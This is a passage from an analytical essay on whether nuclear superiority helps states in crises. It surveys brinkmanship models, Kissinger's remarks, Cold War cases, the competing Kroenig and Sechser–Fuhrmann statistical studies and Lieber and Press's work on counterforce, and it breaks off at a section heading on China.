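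A review from NDU Press (2018) traces his answer to Schelling, who described nuclear crises as "competitions in risk taking". Neither government in such a crisis wants a war, but each takes steps that make an unintended one more likely, such as sending armed bombers into the air or stopping the other's ships at sea. Strategists call this brinkmanship, and it continues until one government can't bear the danger and gives way.

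A short formula shows why superiority could help. Suppose that backing down is worth 0 to a government. If it stands firm, it gains *V* when its rival gives way and loses *C* if disaster strikes, which happens with probability *p*. Its average result from standing firm is (1 − *p*) × *V* − *p* × *C*. This is positive when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *C*), so that fraction is the highest risk of disaster the government should accept.

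Let *V* be 10 and *C* be 100. The limit is 10/110, or about 9 percent. If the government can destroy half of the weapons that would have hit it, *C* falls to 50 and the limit rises to 10/60, or about 17 percent. Suppose its rival's limit is still 9 percent. The crisis works like an auction in which the two sides bid with risk. Once the danger passes 9 percent, the rival does better by giving way, while the superior side could go on up to 17 percent. The superior side wins without firing anything, which Kroenig sees as the point of superiority.

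The limit depends only on the ratio of *V* to *C*, so doubling what a government stands to gain has the same effect as halving what it stands to lose. A weaker state that cares twice as much about the outcome can therefore hold out as long as a rival that would suffer half the damage. Jervis had stressed this kind of difference in resolve. Such differences are a particular problem for extended deterrence, because a state usually cares less about an ally's territory than about its own. The United States needed superiority most where its stakes were lowest, and a moderate lead might not have been enough there.

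In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, Charles Glaser, a leading scholar of nuclear policy, argued that the book had not overcome the long-established case against superiority under mutual vulnerability. He objected that both the terrible war and the somewhat less terrible one are far worse than any leader would accept for the stakes in a crisis. For example, if *V* is 0.1 instead of 10, halving *C* from 100 to 50 still doubles the limit, but only from about 0.1 percent to about 0.2 percent. No government can measure or control the danger in a crisis that finely.

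Kroenig's side can reply that leaders in a crisis accept only a chance of ruin, and that saving 50 million lives matters even to a leader who could lose 100 million. That is true, but the advantage also has to be large enough for leaders to notice and act on. Glaser's argument seems stronger where both sides would lose tens of millions of people whatever happened. The case for superiority is much stronger near nuclear primacy. If the superior state could reduce *C* from 100 to 5, its limit in the original example would be 67 percent, though whether any state could do so is a technical question. Kroenig also offered statistical evidence that superior states tend to win crises, but other scholars dispute it.

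If both governments knew both limits, the one with the lower limit would give way at the start and there would be no crisis. Dangerous crises happen when each side thinks it can outlast the other. A lead therefore reduces the danger only if the weaker side recognises it and believes it matters. A leader who is confident of a 17 percent limit, but faces a rival who doesn't believe in it, may take more risk.

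### Kissinger's question

At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" Opponents of superiority have quoted that question ever since. He also asked what superiority meant at such high numbers of weapons and what anyone could do with it. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* explains that critics at home were attacking him, saying his negotiations left the Soviet Union ahead in throw-weight, the total payload its missiles could carry.

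Five years later Kissinger took the remark back in a footnote to his testimony, attributing it to fatigue and exasperation. He wrote that the race would be futile if both sides kept up, but that if the United States dropped out, a younger group of Soviet leaders would eventually find a use for superiority. He did not explain what that use would be. The rest of his testimony suggests that they would take bolder risks in regional conflicts, where he thought the Soviet Union had already become more aggressive since 1975.

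Frank Church, who chaired the committee, objected to Kissinger that the Soviet Union had provoked crises over Berlin and Cuba when the United States was well ahead. Kissinger answered that American superiority had kept these adventures from succeeding, though it had not deterred them. Church then asked why Soviet leaders would not be more careful now that the two sides were roughly equal. Kissinger said that leaders who had taken such risks while behind would presumably take greater ones once they had caught up.

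His first answer concedes a lot, because if superiority only helps to win crises and does not prevent them, its value depends on every crisis ending before something goes wrong. His second answer is plausible, but so is the opposite view that Soviet leaders gambled in Cuba partly because they were behind and wanted to catch up quickly.

Kissinger (1982), in *The Detente Dilemma*, a magazine extract from his memoirs, put more weight on strengthening local and conventional forces, which he thought was the most urgent task for American defence policy. Conservatives who talked of regaining nuclear superiority, he wrote, soon recoiled from the technical obstacles and the cost. Stronger conventional forces would address the problem of extended deterrence, because a president whose armies could hold West Germany would not have to threaten nuclear war to save it. Tanks and soldiers were expensive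 and unpopular, but they gave the Soviet Union less reason to fear for its missiles than nuclear superiority would.

### Why a race can leave both sides less safe

Suppose each superpower can buy weapons and defences that would halve the damage it suffers in a war. With the same numbers as before, a crisis between them would go as follows.

| Who can halve the damage | American limit | Soviet limit | Who gives way | Risk of war reached |
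|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9% | 9% | Either | About 9% |
| United States only | 17% | 9% | Soviet Union | Just over 9% |
| Soviet Union only | 9% | 17% | United States | Just over 9% |
| Both | 17% | 17% | Either | About 17% |

Each government is better off buying defences, whatever the other does. Buying turns an even contest into a win if its rival has not bought them, and a loss into an even contest if its rival has. But if both buy, the contest is even again and the risk of war in a crisis nearly doubles. Each would lose half as much in that war, so the average harm to each falls only slightly, from about 9 units to about 8. Neighbouring countries without defences would face the higher risk of war without the lower losses. Those lower losses may not last. If each side builds more missiles to overcome the other's defences, *C* climbs back towards 100 and both have spent money without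 benefit.

The table also omits the worst feature of counterforce weapons. Like interceptors, they limit damage far more when their owner fires first, so they lower the threshold at which striking first makes sense. The weapons that let a government stand firm for longer also give it a reason to end the crisis by attacking, and its rival knows this.

*Rethinking the Bomb* cites research showing that the development of American counterforce weapons left Soviet leaders unsure whether they could keep a secure second strike indefinitely, despite strenuous efforts. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) lists the fear of a disarming strike among the standard arguments for threatening an enemy's cities instead of its weapons.

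Supporters of superiority replied that the Soviet Union would race whether or not the United States did. Kissinger quoted Brown's complaint that the Soviets built weapons both when Americans were building and after they stopped. The United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles in 1967. The Soviet Union went from about 220 in 1965 to 860 in 1968, and by mid-1970 it had caught up in the total number of land- and sea-based launchers. This is good evidence that American restraint did not bring quick Soviet restraint. It doesn't show that the Soviet Union wanted superiority, since a country so far behind would have built at that pace just to catch up.

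Kissinger also doubted that arms races cause wars. He blamed the First World War on mobilisation schedules, but those schedules were dangerous because each army feared being the last to mobilise. Counterforce weapons create the same pressure to act first and give leaders much less time to think.

A leader could avoid this outcome if its rival could not catch up. Superiority would then keep its value, and the leader would have to worry only about what a desperate rival might do. The United States was far richer than the Soviet Union and had a four-year head start on the bomb, but its lead in launchers had disappeared by 1970. McGinnis-Welsh warned in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, a 2024 critique of Kroenig's theory, that another attempt at superiority would restart an arms race the United States could not sustain, and recommended secure retaliation backed by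 strong conventional forces.

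## Did being ahead help in the nuclear age?

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, a larger lead than any country has had since. If nuclear superiority wins concessions, the United States should have won many then.

The American lead was less useful than it looked. By the government's count, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The bombs were stored in pieces. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and that in 1948 only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry one. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but it did not expect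 a surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

Soviet leaders made few concessions while the United States alone had the bomb. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make them more willing to compromise. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened communist rule across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

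The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from northern Iran in 1946. President Truman later claimed that he had forced the withdrawal with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one, and Iran had promised Moscow an oil concession. During the Berlin blockade, Washington sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviet Union never shot down the planes supplying the city, and it lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American nuclear monopoly may have encouraged that restraint, but the success of the airlift explains the end of the blockade just as well.

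Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, which means using a threat to make an opponent do something or give something up. The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred Soviet attacks, but it compelled very little. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway argued that American nuclear weapons made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because a concession might look like weakness.

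A country with a temporary lead is tempted to use it before it runs out. Some Air Force officers, and for a time the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten or fight the Soviet Union before it had a nuclear arsenal. Truman's officials rejected the idea in NSC-68, a review of American strategy completed in April 1950. They thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They also doubted that bombing alone would make the Soviet government surrender, and thought the Soviet army could overrun most of Europe and Asia in the meantime. In September Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

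By then the US nuclear monopoly had ended, much sooner than Washington expected. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August. A president who relied on the CIA's estimate and planned to act in the last year of the monopoly would have waited too long.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States still had almost eight warheads for every Soviet one, and its lead in long-range weapons was larger, which McNamara later put at about 17 to 1. When American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy blockaded the island and Khrushchev took the missiles out. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. In RJISSF's *Roundtable 16-33*, which discusses James Lebovic's case against superiority, the political scientist Matthew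 Fuhrmann notes that people often present the crisis as one of the more compelling examples in favor of superiority.

Six of Kennedy's advisers, including McNamara, disagreed. They wrote in a joint *Time* article in September 1982 that the crisis showed "not the significance but the insignificance of nuclear superiority", and they credited American conventional forces. This was during a public argument about President Reagan's nuclear build-up, which may have affected their memories. But McNamara had held a similar view at the time. On the first day of the secret discussions, he said he thought the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, though he reported that the military chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Maxwell Taylor, the chiefs' chairman, later urged McNamara to stand firm because the United States would have the advantage in a general war.

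The historian Marc Trachtenberg compared these accounts with the records in a 1985 article in *International Security*. He found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers had counted warheads and decided they could safely be tough. They worried a lot about escalation. But Trachtenberg thought the imbalance had made a strong impression on Soviet leaders. American strategic forces went on their highest alert of the Cold War, and as far as American intelligence could tell, Soviet forces did not respond in kind, perhaps because their leaders feared provoking an attack. If he is right, American superiority restrained the Soviet Union but did little to embolden the United States.

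Scholars still disagree about how much military advantage the American lead provided. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), concluded that the United States had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first in 1962. Brendan Green and Austin Long objected in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019), after examining what each side's forces could do and what American officials believed about them. If Green and Long are right, Soviet leaders had good reason to be cautious, regardless of what Kennedy's advisers thought.

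The nuclear balance was similar in the Berlin crisis, but there the Soviet Union had overwhelming conventional strength nearby, as the United States had around Cuba. In August 1961 East Germany, with Soviet backing, closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall, and the Western governments let it stand. But Khrushchev did not get Western troops out of West Berlin, which he had been demanding since 1958. Local forces seem to explain the removal of the missiles from Cuba and the survival of the Wall about as well as warhead numbers do, although they don't explain why Khrushchev stopped short of taking West Berlin.

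The American lead may also have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would protect Cuba and even up the balance of power. Medium-range missiles on the island were a quick substitute for the long-range ones he lacked. After the Soviet Union withdrew them, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet build-up was already under way, but the retreat gave Soviet leaders another reason to complete it.

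### Soviet conduct under parity

If American superiority had restrained the Soviet Union, Soviet conduct should have become bolder as that superiority disappeared, and it did outside Europe. Soviet arms and transport supported a Cuban force in Angola that grew to about 36,000 troops in 1976, and another in Ethiopia soon afterwards. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

However, much else had changed. Portugal's African empire had collapsed, leaving rival movements fighting over Angola. After Vietnam, Congress cut off money for the side Washington supported in Angola. The Soviet Union had also acquired more ships and aircraft for distant operations. The historian Piero Gleijeses has argued from Cuban and American documents that Fidel Castro sent the first combat troops to Angola without asking Moscow. Parity may have made Soviet leaders more willing to help, but its effects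 are hard to separate from those of the other factors.

The European record suggests that being ahead did not help. The Berlin crises of 1948, 1958 and 1961 all came when the United States was far ahead, as did the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. Parity should have been most dangerous in Europe, because Western Europe depended on extended deterrence. Yet the four occupying powers reached an agreement on Berlin in 1971, and the city never had a comparable crisis again.

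The most serious superpower confrontation of the 1970s ended without a clear winner. In October 1973, with Israeli forces surrounding an Egyptian army, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned that he might send troops unilaterally. Nixon's advisers put American forces around the world on alert, and the Soviet troops never came. But Washington also pressed Israel to stop, which was most of what Moscow wanted.

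In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (Brookings Institution, 1987), the political scientist Richard Betts examined about a dozen episodes in which leaders made nuclear threats, from the Berlin blockade to President Carter's warning over the Persian Gulf in 1980. He asked whether leaders made these threats because their forces were stronger or because they cared more about what was at stake. Neither explanation fitted well. American presidents made most of their threats while they were ahead, but they made some after their superiority had gone. Even in the 1950s, which later looked like a golden age of American superiority, they did not feel safe from Soviet retaliation. Betts concluded that they were neither consciously bluffing nor prepared for what would follow if a threat failed.

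It is also hard to tell whether a threat worked. President Eisenhower believed that hints of nuclear attack had ended the Korean War in July 1953. But at the end of March, shortly after Stalin's death, China had made a major concession on prisoners of war, the main issue holding up the talks. The clearest American hints came several weeks later, in May.

### Two statistical studies

People who use case studies can disagree about which episodes matter most, so some political scientists have tried to count them all. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two such studies that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

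Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested the brinkmanship theory, in which the side that would suffer less in a war can run more risk. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, tested whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. They expected the weapons not to help, for two reasons. First, a state can't use nuclear weapons to seize most of the things countries argue over. Pakistan, for example, would gain little by bombing Kashmir to take it. Second, carrying out the threat would hurt the state far more than winning the dispute would help it.

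| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | More than 200 military threats demanding a change, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | States with more warheads than their opponent, and states with fewer | Threats by nuclear states, and threats by non-nuclear states |
| Meaning of success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target gave in to the demand |
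| Success rates | 53% with more warheads, 15% with fewer | 20% for nuclear states, over 30% for the others |

Kroenig also used regression, a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of warheads from that of other factors, such as conventional strength and the stakes. Nuclear superiority was still linked to success. Sechser and Fuhrmann used similar methods and found no advantage for nuclear states.

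### Why they disagree

Both could be right. Kroenig counted any serious confrontation, including those in which the stronger state was only defending what it had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann excluded successful deterrence. Superiority may help a state keep what it has but not take more. Sechser and Fuhrmann made this point about the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995, which Kroenig counts as an American victory over China. The United States sent warships and China did not attack Taiwan, so American nuclear weapons can at most have deterred an attack.

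Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, replied that real crises rarely divide neatly into compelling and deterring. Kennedy was compelling Khrushchev if the starting point is the day after the missiles reached Cuba, but deterring him if it is the day before. This objection is fair, but it doesn't address cases in which the stronger side hardly demanded anything. In 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels whom the Soviet Union supported. Moscow denounced the operation and Kroenig recorded an American victory, although, as *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013) points out, Washington had made no demand and Moscow no concession. Glaser raised a broader problem in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book. In many crises between nuclear powers, nobody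 considers using nuclear weapons, so it is unclear why the number of them should affect the result.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also listed the outcomes of the 20 crises. The superior side won 10, the weaker side clearly won two (over the Berlin Wall and in Angola), and nobody won the other eight. Their comparison of the superior side's record to a coin flip is misleading because, as Kroenig argued, its 10 wins should be compared with the weaker side's two, not with the total of 20.

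Kroenig's way of counting caused more trouble. He treated each state's result as a separate observation and split crises with several states into pairs, which turned 20 crises into 26 pairs and 52 observations. The American success over Cuba and the Soviet failure count as two observations, although one follows from the other. Kroenig defended this as standard practice because both sides in a crisis can succeed, or neither. But having more observations makes a statistical result look more certain, so the tests need a correction when the observations come in linked pairs.

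Splitting crises into pairs of countries also created some odd cases. In the Berlin Wall crisis the United States was the superior side and lost, which counts against Kroenig's theory. But he also paired the Soviet Union with Britain and with France, and in those pairs the superior side won. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that both countries were under American protection, and found that the effect of superiority disappeared when they took alliances into account. Kroenig answered that allies do not always act together, as in the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt. He preferred to remove protected states from the data, and said his main results still held.

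Kroenig himself argued that Sechser and Fuhrmann's dataset must be faulty because, as he read their results, almost nothing predicted whether a threat would succeed, and in the few cases where something did, weakness seemed to help. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that this was no surprise, because weak states have good reasons to resist strong ones, including their reputations and domestic politics. A surprising result alone does not show that the data are bad, but there is a reason to be careful with this one.

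States choose which disputes to turn into crises. Suppose, hypothetically, that a nuclear state and a non-nuclear state each have 100 disputes with weaker neighbours. The nuclear state's neighbours quietly give way in 70 of them. It makes threats in the other 30, where its opponents are the most stubborn, and succeeds in 6. The non-nuclear state's neighbours give way in 40, and it makes threats in the other 60 and succeeds in 18. The nuclear state's threats succeed 20 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the non-nuclear state, but it gets its way in 76 disputes overall, compared with 58.

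Downes and Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024) that this kind of selection continues as a crisis escalates. States drop out when the likely benefits no longer seem worth the risk, so those that remain tend to be evenly matched in combined strength and commitment. A weak state that remains probably cares a great deal about the outcome. Crisis results could therefore look fairly balanced even if nuclear weapons had mattered earlier. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection and reported the same result, but no correction can recover disputes that ended before anyone recorded them.

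One way around the problem is to look at who starts crises. If nuclear superiority intimidates opponents, they should challenge the superior state less often. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tested this with several measures of the nuclear balance, and its results cast doubt on the view that superiority benefits a state.

### What happened when others checked

Harvard political scientists Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013). They first repaired a faulty variable that had sorted the 26 linked pairs into only 17 groups. The repair made the estimated effect of superiority much less precise. In the original study, if superiority had no effect, a link at least as strong as the one Kroenig found would have appeared by chance about 0.3 percent of the time. The repair raised this to 3.9 percent, and a further correction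 for small samples raised it to 7.2 percent, above Kroenig's 5 percent limit.

They then questioned several of Kroenig's historical judgements. France had no usable bomb in 1961, and Israel probably had none at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Kroenig had relied on Kissinger's memoirs to reclassify the Soviet–Chinese border clash of 1969 from a stalemate to a Soviet victory, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. Estimates of India's arsenal ranged from almost nothing to 90 warheads, and estimates of Pakistan's from 24 to 90, so nobody could say with confidence which country was superior in 1999 or 2001.

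Each of these corrections is debatable, so Higgins and colleagues tested how likely a reader would have to think they were right before the original result failed. They built hundreds of versions of the dataset, applying the corrections at random with a chosen probability. At a probability of only about 5 percent, the effect of superiority was no longer statistically significant, even at the looser 10 percent significance level. Without the India and Pakistan changes, the effect lost significance at a probability of about 20 percent.

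A deeper problem is that states with nuclear superiority nearly always had conventional superiority too. The only exceptions in Kroenig's data were the crises over Angola and Afghanistan. No statistical method can reliably separate two advantages that the same states held at the same time. When Higgins and colleagues measured conventional strength differently, the evidence that nuclear superiority helped became very weak.

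They found a more consistent link between winning and having a second-strike capability. This fits the argument that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size, but, as they acknowledged, the finding comes from the same few crises and should be treated with the same caution.

*The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan, 2022) challenged an assumption shared by both sides of the debate, that counting warheads shows who is ahead. Governments also consider the quality and type of each other's weapons, and they often have poor information. When Logan repeated two prominent studies with other measures of the balance, the results changed. Archives and interviews also showed that American and Soviet leaders judged the balance inconsistently and did not always use the same standards as each other.

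In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of long-range missiles he did not have, and many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead and opening a "missile gap". In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Coding the Berlin crisis of 1958 from warhead counts would show clear American superiority, but many Americans did not see it that way at the time.

Later work has not settled the matter. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) presents statistical research suggesting that superiority might even be a disadvantage in a crisis. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) use evidence from nuclear crises to argue that the theory behind superiority fails. In *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, Debs (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a larger arsenal can matter in war,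 but finds that even then it clearly makes its owner safer only under narrow conditions.

### How much can twenty crises show?

The evidence that nuclear superiority helped is fragile because it depends on how a few crises are counted. On Sechser and Fuhrmann's list, the superior side won 10 of the 12 crises that had a winner. If superiority made no difference and each result were a coin toss, the superior side would do at least that well about 2 percent of the time. That looks like good evidence for Kroenig, but leaving out Congo, where Washington demanded nothing, and counting Taiwan as a draw reduces the record to 8 wins out of 10. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 5 percent. Suez is also an odd win to credit to superiority, since both superpowers wanted Britain and France to stop. Without it, the record is 7 out of 9, and the probability rises to 9 percent.

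Even this is too generous, because the crises were not independent. The Soviet Union took part in 15 of the 20, often under the same leaders, who remembered the previous crisis. The data also can't provide a new test of Kroenig's theory. He has explained that he expected superiority not to matter, found the correlation, and then spent months developing a theory to explain it. There is nothing wrong with doing research in that order, but testing the theory requires new crises, and there have been very few.

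This evidence is consistent with superiority giving a small advantage or none. It counts against the idea that a large lead lets a state dictate terms, since the United States could not do that even with a monopoly. We can learn much less from it about a lead big enough to remove the fear of retaliation, because in 1949 Soviet armies could still have taken Western Europe, and in 1962 Kennedy could not be sure of destroying every Soviet missile before launch.

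## Can a nuclear power escape mutual vulnerability?

A lead that removed the fear of retaliation would be worth far more than the leads the United States had in 1949 and 1962. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States was on the verge of such a lead and could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of either Russia or China in a first strike. American weapons had improved steadily since the end of the Cold War, while Russia's force had shrunk and China was modernising its own very slowly.

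### A surprise attack on Russia

Lieber and Press modelled an attack on Russia because it was the harder case, with the same kind of calculation Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible. The simulated attack sent 2,890 American warheads against 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target, as the political scientist James Wirtz noted in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters about the article. Lieber and Press assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets, such as missile silos, and the fastest ones to the Russian forces that could react soonest. They also aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or low-flying cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, because they believed Russia's warning network would probably miss both.

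The scenario takes place on an ordinary peacetime day, with Russia's missile submarines in port, its bombers crowded onto a few airfields, and its truck-mounted missiles in their garrisons. The United States has secretly brought its own forces to full readiness, and its first warheads land before Russia can launch anything. In the model, this attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian missile submarine, bomber base and long-range land-based missile.

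In a shorter version for *Foreign Affairs*, Lieber and Press reported that the result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they had assumed, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. But they expected an attack to fail against a Russian force that was already on alert.

### The odds against a hundred silos

Accuracy matters more in such a model than explosive power. Analysts usually calculate the chance that a warhead destroys a silo as 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²), where *r* is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo and *c* is the radius of the circle in which half the warheads land. If *r* and *c* are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Doubling the missile's accuracy halves *c* and raises the chance to 94 percent, while doubling the warhead's power raises it only to 67 percent, because *r* grows with the cube root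 of the power.

Even with very reliable warheads, an attacker may fail to destroy every silo. Suppose it aims two warheads at each silo, each warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, and failures are independent. Each silo then has a 1 percent chance of surviving. If there are 100 silos, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent.

| Warheads per silo | Average survivors if each warhead has an 80% chance | Chance that none survives | Average survivors if each has a 90% chance | Chance that none survives |
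|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Almost 0 | 10 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Under 2% | 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 85% | 0.01 | 99% |

An attack that leaves an average of one silo intact fails to disarm the enemy almost two times out of three, and a single surviving missile may carry several warheads. An attacker who wants to be 90 percent sure of destroying every silo has to reduce the average to about a tenth of a silo, which is why a disarming strike needs so many weapons per target.

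The table also assumes that failures are independent, and some would not be. A flaw in a guidance system could make hundreds of warheads miss in the same direction, and debris from the first explosions could destroy warheads arriving later. If there is a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that ruins the whole attack, adding more warheads of the same type cannot raise the chance of success above 95 percent. Nobody has ever tested for such faults by firing hundreds of missiles at once. Scientific American's *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) concluded from such uncertainties that American fears of a Soviet strike on American silos were exaggerated. The same uncertainties apply to an American strike.

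### Would Russia have been asleep?

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, criticized the model's inputs. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 58 percent fewer land-based long-range missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. In *Open to question* (2006), Podvig replied that the United States had also halved its land-based missiles and cut its submarines by more than half since the Cold War. Lieber and Press had also stressed the poor state of Russia's bombers. Podvig argued in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that this was irrelevant because neither Soviet nor Russian planners had ever expected bombers to survive an attack.

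Podvig's objection about mobile missiles was more serious. Russia might soon have only 150 land-based missiles, but about half of them would be on trucks. Lieber and Press set these aside because they rarely left their garrisons. Podvig agreed that patrols were probably infrequent but thought it was a stretch to assume there were none. If a tenth of the 75 or so mobile missiles were on patrol during the attack, seven or eight would survive even if every silo were destroyed.

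Podvig also thought it impossible that Russian leaders would learn of the attack only when the warheads exploded. Russia's radar coverage had a gap to the east, but missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach every target that a first strike had to destroy, so other missiles would have to come from elsewhere. Lieber and Press did not accept this, and the two sides still disagreed about the radar gap after replying to each other, according to *Nuclear primacy again* (2006).

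A government that expects warning of an attack can plan to launch its missiles before they are destroyed, so even accurate warheads might hit empty silos. This makes a disarming strike much harder, but a false alarm could start a war.

Wirtz doubted that anyone would want to launch such an attack. In quiet times, Russian forces might be easy to destroy, but an American president would have no reason to do it. In a crisis the president might have one, but by then Russia would have sent submarines to sea and moved missiles out of their garrisons. Even a small chance of retaliation would deter almost anyone. Wirtz cited an estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads could kill between 25 million and 66 million Americans.

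Lieber and Press answered that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which Germany had surprised in June 1941, was unlikely to start doing so. They also expected dispersal to help less as Russian crews lost their skills and American tracking improved. China had so few long-range missiles that putting them on alert would barely help.

Lieber and Press's own example of how primacy might be useful shows why alerts are dangerous. They suggested that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, it might privately warn Chinese leaders that any move to ready their nuclear forces could trigger an immediate disarming strike. To comply, a frightened government would have to leave its forces vulnerable and trust its enemy not to attack. Without that trust, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to disperse or launch their missiles as fast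 as possible. Lieber and Press admitted that the risks would be great.

### How little retaliation is enough?

The political scientist Tom Sauer argued in his letter that primacy hardly mattered. He thought a single accurate weapon that could survive an attack was enough to deter the attack, since no American interest was worth the loss of a major city. Lieber and Press pointed out that many governments had risked far more than a city in the world wars. However, few of those governments expected to lose as much as they did, so their decisions may show that leaders badly misjudge wars rather than that they would knowingly sacrifice so much.

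The early Cold War is a better example. In the 1950s the United States planned to launch an enormous nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although its leaders were never certain of escaping retaliation. Lieber and Press argue that the plan changed only when those leaders expected that surviving Soviet weapons could destroy several American cities. That threshold is well above Sauer's single weapon, although no president ever had to decide whether to carry out the plan.

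Jeffrey Lantis, another of the letter-writers, asked how primacy had helped the United States. He argued that the country had undoubted primacy over Iraq, Iran and North Korea, yet none of them had given way. Lieber and Press replied that primacy would matter only in crises where the most vital American interests were at stake. That may be true, but there have been very few such crises, and the evidence from them is disputed.

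### Accuracy and hiding

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) extended the argument from the American and Russian arsenals to nuclear weapons in general. They thought technology was undermining two common ways of protecting these weapons, strong shelters and concealment.

The evidence is clearest for shelters. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the chance was about 90 percent, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, which summarizes an article by the same authors. By the formula above, achieving that improvement through explosive power alone would require a warhead about 120 times as powerful. American missile submarines had been useful mainly against cities and other soft targets, which made them ideal for retaliation, but they can now also destroy silos in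 a first strike.

Greater accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads, which could produce far less radioactive fallout. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) considered whether conventional bombs could now replace nuclear weapons in such an attack. They thought nuclear weapons still had a large advantage, because the smallest American one explodes with the force of about 300 tons of TNT, compared with 3 to 5 tons for the largest conventional bombs, which have to hit a silo directly to destroy it.

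Hidden weapons are harder to assess. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and faster data processing. Speed matters because mobile missiles can move after they are sighted. A missile truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last sighting after half an hour. If a warhead can destroy the truck from 3 kilometres away, covering that area would take more than 50 warheads. If the warheads arrive six minutes after the sighting, four are enough.

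The hider can improve too, with decoys, tunnels, jammers and attacks on the seeker's satellites. Showing that the seeker is winning therefore requires comparing both sides' improvements, not just listing better sensors. Lieber and Press conceded in 2016 that many countries could greatly increase the survivability of their forces, given enough time and motivation. The Belfer Center summary likewise predicts that the most powerful countries will keep forces that can survive, while weaker ones will struggle to. So the case that the seeker is winning is much stronger against North Korea's forces than against China's or Russia's.

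Lieber and Press also used their findings to argue against disarmament. A treaty that cuts nuclear weapons gives a first strike fewer targets to hit, but does not limit the conventional missiles, sensors and interceptors that would help in the attack. Schelling had calculated that cuts could make a disarming strike easier, and better non-nuclear weapons increase that danger.

### Should the United States limit damage from China?

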